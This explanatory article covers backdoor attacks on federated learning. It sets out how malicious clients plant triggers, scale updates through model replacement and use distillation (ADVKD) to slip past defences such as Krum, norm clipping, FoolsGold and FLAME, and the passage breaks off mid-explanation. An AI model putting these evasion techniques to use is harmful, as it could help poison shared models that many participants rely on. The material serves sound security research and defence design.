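# Knowledge distillation used to weaken defences against backdoor attacks in federated learning

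## Federated learning, backdoors and distillation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants keep to themselves. Each participant, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The server combines these changes to improve the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data such as typed messages and photographs on phones, which are useful for training but often private.

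The server has no access to the data, so it cannot check what a participant trained on. A malicious participant can therefore plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that makes the shared model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Many defences discard or limit contributions that differ from the rest. Knowledge distillation, which trains one model to match another's output probabilities, can make a malicious contribution differ less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* with a method called Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (ADVKD).

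### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The participants, which the literature calls clients, can number in the millions, and McMahan and colleagues found diminishing returns from involving more of them at once. So each round uses only some of them:

1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each selected client trains its copy on its own data, usually passing over that data several times.
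3. Each client returns its update, meaning the difference between its trained parameters and the global parameters it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model, which becomes the starting point of the next round.

This procedure goes by the name of federated averaging, or FedAvg. Write $G_t$ for the parameters of the global model in round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ for the total held by all the selected clients. Then

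$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return updates of +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05 for this parameter, the weighted average is 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.03 = +0.02, and the parameter moves to 0.52. The server repeats this for every parameter, and even a small image classifier has millions. Some versions weight all clients equally and multiply the sum of their updates by a server learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves in each round.

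Averaging the parameters of several neural networks can produce a working network if they all started training from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images each. Their average was a bad model when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it fitted the full training set much better than either of them did. In federated learning, every client in a round starts from the same global model, which is why averaging works and why a server can meaningfully compare one update with another.

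*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes FedAvg as the most used aggregation algorithm. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists it for all fourteen of the platforms examined, and reports finding no built-in protection against harmful updates in eleven of them.

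### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor outside federated learning. In *BadNets*, they trained a classifier of US street signs that identified a stop sign as a speed limit when it had a special sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class. Such a network can perform as well on ordinary images as the best networks without a backdoor, so a user who tests it on those images has no reason to suspect it.

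Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) call a backdoor semantic when its trigger is a feature of an unmodified input. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, they made an image classifier label green cars as birds and a text predictor complete a particular half-sentence about pasta with the word "delicious". Most experiments on distillation and backdoors, including those on ADVKD, use a simpler kind of backdoor, in which the attacker stamps a small pixel pattern on an image.

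Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and an attacker wants it to stay where it was. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, define it over inputs that do not already belong to that class:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(x \oplus g) = y^* \;\big|\; y \neq y^*\big]$$

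Here $f$ is the model, $x \oplus g$ is the input with trigger $g$ applied, $y$ is the true class and $y^*$ is the target class. Excluding inputs from the target class matters when comparing papers, because Wang and colleagues divide by the whole test set. On a balanced test set of ten classes, a model with no backdoor would then score close to 10% for recognising members of the target class, so a reported 10% can mean that the attack failed completely. The gap is small near the top of the scale, where a true 90% becomes about 91%.

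### What a malicious client controls

Bagdasaryan and colleagues listed the attacker's powers, and Wang and colleagues later adopted the list. On each client it holds, the attacker controls the training data, the labels and the training procedure, and it can edit the trained parameters before submitting them. It can also change its approach from round to round, since every selected client receives the current global model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that if the server weights updates by dataset size, a client can also lie about that size.

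The attacker cannot change how the server combines updates or how honest clients train. It also cannot control when the server selects malicious clients, although many published attacks assume that some take part in every round. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure that at least four of the ten are malicious. They consider a malicious share of 1% to 10% realistic. Under random selection, with clients that also differed in data, hardware and connections, the attacks they tested became less stable and depended more on the dataset, though several still achieved high success on image and text tasks.

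Differences in the number of malicious clients also confound comparisons between attacks. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the finished model responds to the whole trigger. Earlier papers credited DBA's strength to this splitting, but they compared it with a single-client attack, so DBA also had more attackers. Lian and colleagues separated the two effects in 875 paired runs. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning. DBA is one of the two baseline attacks in the ADVKD experiments. In most of those tests it has four malicious clients and the other baseline has one, so differences between their results may also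 partly reflect the number of attackers.

### Dilution, and the first answer to it

A client that trains on triggered images with false labels will usually backdoor its own copy of the model. Getting the backdoor into the global model is harder, because the server averages the malicious update with honest ones. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 100 clients took part, ten per round, and the server moved the global model by one hundredth of each update, so a single malicious update had 1% of its intended effect. Honest training in rounds without a malicious client then gradually removes what remains. With a pixel-pattern trigger, poisoning the training data alone left the success rate at 10%, the rate a model achieves just by correctly recognising images that belong to the target class.

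Their answer was to enlarge the update. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants the server to end the round with exactly that model. Late in training the honest updates point in various directions and roughly cancel, so the next global model is approximately $G_t + \Delta/100$, where $\Delta$ is the malicious update. Setting this equal to $X$ gives

$$\Delta \approx 100\,(X - G_t)$$

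Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. After a single malicious update, the global model's accuracy on the backdoor task rose to almost 100%, then declined gradually over later rounds. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. When the attacker took part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients was as effective with model replacement as controlling 20% was with poisoned data alone.

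An update a hundred times its natural size is easy to notice, however. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) considers the obvious countermeasure, in which the server ignores any update whose length, or norm, exceeds a threshold $M$. A milder version, norm clipping, shrinks the update to the threshold:

$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta \rVert / M)}$$

If $M$ equals the length of the original, unscaled update, clipping completely cancels the scaling. Nguyen and colleagues therefore consider plain scaling naive against current defences. Wang and colleagues excluded scaled one-round attacks from their experiments, reasoning that a defence such as Krum, which selects updates close to their neighbours, would detect them.

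Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies. The first was that the server may be unable to inspect individual updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, reveals only the combined result, because individual updates might leak clients' private data. It is a real obstacle to inspection where it is used, but Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not use it. The second reply was that the attacker could add a penalty to its own training to favour backdoored models that a detector would accept. The attacker then optimises how the update looks as well as the backdoor itself. This idea has lasted longer than scaling, and ADVKD uses distillation for a similar purpose.

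### Clients whose data differ

Any search for unusual updates has to allow for honest clients with unusual data. If a server split one large dataset among its clients at random, each share would resemble the whole, and honest updates would resemble one another. Such data are independent and identically distributed (IID). Real clients usually have non-IID data, which differ from one client to the next. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and a specialist hospital treats few of the diseases that a general hospital does.

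Researchers usually simulate the differences by dividing a standard dataset unevenly, using proportions drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They drew a set of class proportions for each of 100 clients, then gave the client 500 images in those proportions. A concentration parameter, $\alpha$, controls how evenly the classes are mixed. Each client's share approaches 50 images of every class as $\alpha$ grows very large, and 500 images of a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The ADVKD experiments use an $\alpha$ of 0.5 by default, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9. These values are only roughly comparable with each other or with those of Hsu and colleagues, who divide $\alpha$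 among the ten classes, whereas other researchers often apply the full value to each class.

Skewed client data reduce accuracy even without an attacker. With five clients per round and one pass over the local data, Hsu and colleagues saw the accuracy of FedAvg fall to around 35% as clients approached one class each, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all the data in one place. A version that carries momentum over from earlier rounds stayed above 75%. Skewed data also make defence harder, because a client with only two classes of image will push the global model in a direction that few others share. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server should accept such updates by design, because the purpose of federated learning is to learn from varied clients. A strict filter therefore loses some of what honest clients contribute, but loosening it can let malicious updates through.

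### Knowledge distillation

Distillation began as a way of making models smaller. A large network, or an average of many networks, may be accurate but too slow to serve to many users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The method relies on the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers, which contain information that the correct label lacks. In their example, a good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but many times the chance it gives to a carrot.

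A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities without changing their order. For example, a teacher model given a photograph of a cat might produce logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck.

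| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 2 | At T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 87.6% | 69.0% | 52.8% |
| Dog | 3 | 11.8% | 25.4% | 32.0% |
| Truck | 0 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 15.1% |

An ordinary label, or hard label, would be 100% cat. The teacher's probabilities are soft targets, and higher temperatures show more clearly that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck.

The student usually learns from both kinds of target. Mora, Tenison and colleagues, in the survey *Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2024), give the combined loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, in a form equivalent to this:

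$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The cross-entropy term $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the correct label at a temperature of 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the student's probabilities $q$ differ from the teacher's probabilities $p$, both at temperature $T$, and is zero only when they are equal. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between matching the label and matching the teacher.

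A student that cannot yet distinguish cats from dogs might produce logits of 3, 3 and 0 for the same photograph. At a temperature of 1, it gives "cat" a probability of 48.8%, so the cross-entropy is 0.718. At a temperature of 2, its probabilities are 45.0%, 45.0% and 10.0%, and their divergence from the teacher's 69.0%, 25.4% and 5.7% is 0.117. Multiplying by $T^2 = 4$ gives 0.468. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined loss is 0.593.

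The factor $T^2$ compensates for the weaker training signal that soft targets give at high temperatures. Hinton and colleagues show that the slope of the soft-target loss with respect to each student logit is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, and that its magnitude shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$. Multiplying by $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms steady when the temperature changes.

The same expression shows why a teacher can restrain its student. A hard label lowers the student's score for "dog" as long as the student gives "dog" any probability. The soft-target term lowers that score only until the student gives "dog" the teacher's 25.4%, and raises it if the student goes below that. A student trained with a large $\lambda$ therefore tends to stay close to its teacher's outputs, including those for classes other than the labelled one.

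Hinton and colleagues tested how much a smaller network (the student) could learn from a large network's soft targets on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set and the smaller one made 146. Training the smaller network with the soft targets, at a temperature of 20, reduced its errors to 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so its only information about that digit was the small probabilities the large network assigned to 3 for images of other digits. After they corrected a single bias value for that class, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

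In federated learning, distillation lets clients with different network architectures train together by exchanging outputs instead of parameters, which can also reduce communication. Servers use it to merge client models and, in some defences, to remove backdoors from a model. Honest clients use it during local training to limit drift from the global model on non-IID data. The distillation loss does not require the teacher to be larger or more accurate than the student, and ADVKD's teacher is the global model that every selected client has just received.

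## What robust-aggregation defences measure

A server receives each update as a list of numbers, one for every parameter of the model. It can treat the list as an arrow that starts at the current global model and ends at the client's trained model. It can then calculate the length of each arrow, the distance between the tips of two arrows and the angle between them. The distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists. For the angle, the server computes the cosine similarity

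$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus this number. If a client multiplies its update by 100, the length changes and so does the distance from other updates, but the direction stays the same.

The main defences differ in which of these quantities they use and in what they assume about honest and malicious clients. In the rest of this section, $n$ is the number of updates in a round and $f$ is the largest number of malicious updates the server expects.

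| Defence | What the server computes | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Summed squared distance to the nearest $n-f-2$ other updates | Uses only the lowest-scoring update | Honest updates lie close together |
| Multi-Krum | The same score | Averages several low-scoring updates | Honest updates lie close together |
| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value of each parameter | Uses the middle values | Most clients are honest and send similar values |
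| Trimmed mean | The order of the values for each parameter | Drops both extremes and averages the rest | The share dropped at each end is at least the malicious share |
| Norm clipping | The length of each update | Shortens long updates | A harmful update has to be long |
| FoolsGold | Cosine similarity between clients' updates | Gives less weight to clients that resemble one another | Malicious clients share a goal and honest ones have varied data |
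| FLAME | Cosine distance between models, then length | Discards outliers, clips the rest and adds noise | Most clients are honest, and noise can remove what the filter misses |

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum for distributed training in which some machines, called Byzantine, may send anything, through malfunction or malice. The paper proves that averaging cannot tolerate even one Byzantine machine, because a machine that knows the other updates can choose its own to give the average any value. Two colluding machines can also defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an extremely distant update, which drags the centre of the set away from the honest updates, and the other sends an update at the new centre, which the rule then selects.

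Krum avoids this by leaving the most distant updates out of each score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to update $i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

For example, with a single-parameter model, six updates and $f=1$, each score sums the squared distances to the three nearest neighbours. Five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. If a sixth client sends 3.0, its nearest neighbours are 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, and its score is 1.7² + 1.8² + 1.9² = 9.74. If it sends 1.4 instead, its score is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.14.

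| Update | Score when the sixth is 3.0 | Score when the sixth is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Sixth update | 9.74 | 0.14 |

Krum rejects the update at 3.0 by a wide margin. When the sixth update is at 1.4, it has the same score as the honest one at 0.9. The score measures only position, so the two tie even if the client at 1.4 trained on triggered images with false labels and the client at 0.9 trained on genuine but slightly unusual data. An update at 1.1 would score 0.02 and tie for the best score. In a model with only one parameter, such an update would be identical to an honest one and therefore harmless. In a model with millions of parameters, many different updates lie at the same distance from the rest, and some of them may carry a backdoor.

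Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest, so Blanchard and colleagues suggested repeating the selection $m$ times, removing each chosen update from the list, and averaging the chosen updates. Most later work uses a version that needs less computation, which computes the scores once and averages the $m$ lowest-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) call this rule Multi-Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, and *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for research on robust federated learning, includes it as an aggregator. Some papers also change the score slightly. For example, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) leaves out the $f$ furthest updates when computing each score, while the original leaves out $f+1$.

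With $m=5$ in the example, Multi-Krum drops the update at 3.0 and returns 1.1, the honest average. If the sixth client sends 1.4 instead, Multi-Krum keeps the four updates that score 0.06 and one of the two that score 0.14. One of those two is honest and the other is malicious, and the server's tie-breaking rule determines which is dropped.

### Median and trimmed mean

A server can combine the clients' values for one parameter at a time instead of judging each client's update as a whole. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two such rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the same fixed share of values from the top and bottom, then averages the rest.

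In the example with a sixth update of 3.0, the ordinary mean is 1.42. The median is 1.15, halfway between 1.1 and 1.2, and the trimmed mean, which drops one value at each end, is also 1.15. Both results stay the same if the sixth value is 1.4 or 3,000. They are still above the honest average of 1.1, so these rules limit the influence of an extreme value but don't remove it. Neither rule identifies malicious clients. A backdoored update may have its extreme values dropped for some parameters and still contribute to the result for all the others.

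### Norm clipping

Norm clipping limits how far one client can move the model in a round but does not change the direction of the client's update. If 30 clients have equal weight and the threshold $M$ is 3, no client can move the average update by more than 0.1.

The threshold $M$ is hard to choose. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, the researchers trained a classifier on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round, one of them malicious. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a threshold of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise to the parameters. The researchers gave no general method for choosing the threshold or the amount of noise. Wang and colleagues criticise the method because the right threshold depends on the model,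 the data and the training settings, and a wrong one either damages the model or lets the attack through.

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves some attacks possible. According to *RoFL* (2021), norm bounds are of limited use against attacks that exploit a model's ability to memorise.

### FoolsGold

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, considered an attacker who joins under many identities (sybils). Krum works only if the number of malicious clients stays below a limit, which an attacker who can create identities freely will exceed. Sybils share a goal, so their updates should point in more similar directions than those of honest clients with varied data. The paper's defence, FoolsGold, therefore gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar to one another.

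Updates from a single round vary at random, so the server adds up each client's updates over past rounds and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. An honest client may resemble a sybil by chance, so a step called pardoning scales down its similarity to any client that more closely resembles another client. Each client's weight is then 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server divides all the weights by the largest and pushes the results towards 0 or 1.

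Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and one honest client has a similarity of 0.5 to both. Pardoning multiplies the honest client's 0.5 by 0.5/0.95, which gives 0.26. The initial weights are 0.74 for the honest client and 0.05 for each sybil. Dividing these by the largest weight gives 1 and 0.07. At the setting used in the paper's experiments, the last step turns any weight below about 0.38 into 0 and any above about 0.62 into 1, so the honest client keeps its full influence and the sybils have none.

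FoolsGold performed worst against a lone attacker, whose updates have no other malicious updates to resemble. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a defence such as Multi-Krum. Krum would favour a tight group of malicious updates by giving them low scores, whereas FoolsGold would give them low weights. For most of the published FoolsGold results, Fung and colleagues used a simplified version that compares only the current round's updates, and they tested the use of past rounds separately.

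### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined a filter, a clipping step and added noise:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of submitted models. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then looks for a dense group containing more than half of them. The server discards every model outside this group.
2. It measures the length of every update, including those of the discarded models, and takes the median as the clipping threshold $S_t$. Any remaining update longer than $S_t$ shrinks to that length.
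3. It averages the remaining models and adds random Gaussian noise to each parameter. The standard deviation of the noise is a fixed multiple of $S_t$.

The threshold does not have to be set by hand, and it falls during training as honest updates become shorter. As long as most clients are honest, an attacker cannot push the median beyond the range of honest lengths. The drawback of using the median is that about half of all updates are longer than it in every round, with or without an attack.

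Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls both the direction and the length of an update can make it arbitrarily hard to detect, and they designed the filter to remove only the models with the greatest effect. Noise is added to counter the malicious models that remain, and filtering and clipping reduce how much is needed. In a test on network traffic with 40 malicious clients out of 100, noise alone eliminated the backdoor completely only at a standard deviation of 0.10, where accuracy on the main task was 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 100%.

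### What the proofs guarantee

The theorem about Krum concerns the direction in which the model moves. If its conditions hold, Krum's output points on average within 90 degrees of the true gradient, the direction that training should follow, and the model eventually reaches a region where the gradient is small. Blanchard and colleagues assume that:

- the number of updates exceeds $2f+2$;
- honest machines send independent estimates of the same gradient, drawn from the same distribution;
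- these estimates vary little compared with the length of the gradient itself.

The last condition is hard to meet. For 20 updates with up to four malicious ones, the formula requires the typical error of an honest estimate to be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. Gradients shrink as a model approaches a good solution, so the condition eventually fails, and Byzantine machines can then exploit the noise to influence the choice.

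The proof also allows Krum to choose a malicious update. It shows only that such an update cannot be far from the true gradient, because its score must be no higher than any honest update's. In one ten-client experiment in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model still reached good accuracy on its main task.

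Bareilles and colleagues gave the first comparable proof for Multi-Krum in 2026. They divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest updates by the spread of the honest updates, which is their average squared distance from that average. For 20 updates, four of them malicious, their formulas put the worst-case ratio between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with $m=16$, and between 1.3 and 7.8 for Krum. Because the guarantee limits this ratio, the squared error it permits doubles when the spread doubles.

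Yin and colleagues proved limits of a different kind, on the error of the finished model. Suppose $K$ clients hold $s$ examples each, all from the same distribution, and a share $b$ of the clients is Byzantine. For strongly convex problems, in which the loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, no method can make the error smaller than the order of

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sK}}$$

The trimmed mean reaches this limit, up to constant and logarithmic factors, under further assumptions about how the gradients vary. With 100 clients, 100 examples per client and 10% of the clients malicious, both terms are 0.01, so the malicious clients add about as much error as the limited data do. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions the worst-case error of both coordinate-wise rules exceeds the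 best achievable by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for a model with $d$ parameters, which is 1,000 for a model with a million.

These results concern the loss on ordinary data, so they do not rule out a backdoor. A backdoored model can have as low a loss on ordinary data as a clean one, because those data do not contain the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that such aggregation rules ensure convergence but not integrity. A successful backdoor attack on Krum therefore does not contradict the theorem about Krum.

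FLAME's theorem is an exception because it addresses backdoors. It treats a model as free of backdoors if the noise provides enough differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a change in the training data can alter the result. However, the formal argument covers only linear models, and the support for neural networks is experimental. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any filter or robust rule that lets the model learn will also pass a backdoored update that deviates little enough.

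### Non-IID data and looser thresholds

Most of these guarantees assume that honest updates lie close together, but non-IID data spread them out. Suppose the five honest clients in the Krum example have more varied data and send 0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.0. Their average is still 1.1. A malicious update at 2.4 now scores 2.49, while the honest update at 0.2 scores 2.93. Multi-Krum with $m=5$ therefore discards the honest update at 0.2, keeps the malicious one and returns 1.54. With the original, closely grouped updates, the same malicious update would have scored 4.34, and no honest update would have scored more than 0.14.

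A fixed threshold has the same problem. In the first example, a server could reject scores above 0.14 and still accept every honest client, and an attacker could go no higher than 1.4. In the second example, accepting every honest client means raising the threshold to 2.93, which lets the attacker go as high as 2.48. Keeping the stricter threshold would exclude honest clients, often the ones whose data differ most from everyone else's.

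*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy a "robustness tax", and notes that it occurs even when nobody attacks. With $n=20$ and $f=4$, Multi-Krum with $m=16$ drops four updates in every round, whether or not they are malicious. Fung and colleagues observed that Multi-Krum removed honest clients when sybils' updates varied less than those of honest clients on non-IID data. Skewed data can also split honest updates into several groups. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that Krum may then switch between groups, or select a malicious update that lies between them as the consensus.

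One remedy is to average small random groups of updates before applying the robust rule. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) shows that groups of size $s$ reduce the variance between inputs by a factor of $s$, but can multiply the malicious share by up to $s$, since one bad update contaminates its whole group. For example, pairing 20 updates, four of them malicious, gives ten averages, of which up to four are contaminated. Krum requires $n > 2f+2$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $f$ the number that are malicious. The original 20 updates meet this condition, since $2f+2$ is 10, but ten averages with four contaminated do not.

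Researchers disagree about how well FoolsGold works on non-IID data. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues found that it worked on only one of their three datasets, and attributed that success to the data being highly non-IID. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes its performance on non-IID data as poor, because honest updates may also align. Both can be right, because data can be non-IID in different ways. If every client has a different mix of data, honest updates point in different directions and sybils stand out, but if several clients share the same unusual mix, such as mostly photos of dogs, their updates will resemble those of sybils.

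FLAME's filter also weakened as the data became more skewed. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 clients into ten groups and increased the share of each client's images that came from its group's class. At high shares the filter no longer identified the backdoored models, although the noise still suppressed the backdoor. Accuracy fell only from 91.9% at a share of 60% to 91.0% at 100%, but the researchers ran this test late in training, when excluding honest clients does little damage.

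*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which some backdoor attacks became less effective as client data grew more varied. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) advises defenders to filter more cautiously on non-IID data. It adds that when clients differ greatly, the server may need a trusted signal from outside the updates, such as a test on a separate dataset.

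### When the server cannot see the updates

In their basic form, all the defences above need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In the protocol described in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

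For example, suppose three clients hold the values 2, 3 and 5 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. The first and second clients share the mask 40, the first and third share 71, and the second and third share 18.

| Client | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | + 40 + 71 | 13 |
| Second | 3 | − 40 + 18 | 81 |
| Third | 5 | − 71 − 18 | 16 |

The numbers sent add up to 110, which is 10 modulo 100, the correct total. Each number looks random by itself. The server can compute FedAvg from the total, but it cannot recover the distances, lengths, angles or middle values that robust aggregation requires. Giving up secure aggregation to look for backdoors would expose every honest client's update.

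Cryptography can partly reconcile privacy with the search for backdoors. An update's length is the easiest property to check, because a client can prove that its update is short enough without reference to anyone else's. *RoFL* does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing it. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) instead builds a robust rule entirely from repeated secure averages.

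Comparing clients with one another is harder. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020) proposes BREA, a system in which clients split their updates into secret shares and the protocol computes on those shares. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (2024) reports that other schemes either give up some privacy or need two separate servers. BREA addressed only IID data. According to *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021), the main obstacle to extending it beyond IID data is that the server would still have to determine whether an update deviates because the client is malicious or because its data are unusual.

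## Why training on false labels makes an update stand out

A defence that compares updates can catch a backdoor only if planting it makes an update unusual. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference between malicious and honest updates to false labels. The attacker usually stamps a trigger on ordinary training images and relabels them as the target class. A photograph of a cat with a small pattern in the corner still shows a cat, so training a model to call it a dog also weakens the parameters that recognise cats, while honest clients are strengthening them.

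Wang and colleagues compare triggered images with those made by two training techniques, mixup, which blends two images, and cutmix, which pastes part of one image onto another. Both techniques also blend the labels. A cat photograph with a trigger added is also a mixture, mostly cat and a little trigger, but the attacker's label leaves out the cat.

### The gradient on each logit

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. Let $y_i$ be 1 for the labelled class $c$ and 0 for every other class. With the softmax probabilities $p_i$ at a temperature of 1, the loss is

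$$L = -\sum_i y_i \ln p_i = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises. The term $-z_c$ contributes −1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, which is $-y_i$. The logarithm contributes $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of the labelled class and lowers all the others. Suppose that for a photograph of a cat, the global model outputs logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and that adding the trigger does not yet change them.

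| Class | Logit | Probability | Gradient with the label "cat" | Gradient with the label "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true class) | 4 | 0.936 | −0.064 | +0.936 |
| Dog (target class) | 1 | 0.047 | +0.047 | −0.953 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.017 | +0.017 | +0.017 |

Training on the honest label raises the cat logit slightly, while training on the false label lowers it sharply. The two gradients point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.96, and the false label's gradient is more than 16 times as long.

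The two gradients differ in length because the model is already confident. If it gave each class a probability of one third, both gradients would have the same length and their cosine similarity would be −0.5. False labels should therefore stand out most when the global model is already accurate. The effect should fade once the model has learned the backdoor. If a cat image with the trigger already produces logits of 1 for cat and 4 for dog, the false label gives gradients of only +0.047 for cat and −0.064 for dog.

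### From logits to shared parameters

In a typical classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of features from the preceding layer, $z_i = w_i \cdot a + b_i$, where $a$ lists how strongly each feature responds to the image. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights $w_i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,a$, and for the bias $b_i$ it is $p_i - y_i$. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) used this derivation in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* to explain which parts of an update false labels affect.

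For example, suppose one feature responds to pointed ears with a strength of 2, and another responds to the trigger with a strength of 1. A single training step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights as follows:

| Weight | Unmarked cat labelled "cat" | Triggered cat labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| From ears to cat | +0.013 | −0.187 |
| From ears to dog | −0.009 | +0.191 |
| From trigger to cat | 0 | −0.094 |
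| From trigger to dog | 0 | +0.095 |

The attacker needs only the changes in the last two rows. The changes to the ear weights are a side effect and conflict with honest training. The gradient then passes back to earlier layers, where it weakens features that favour "cat" over "dog".

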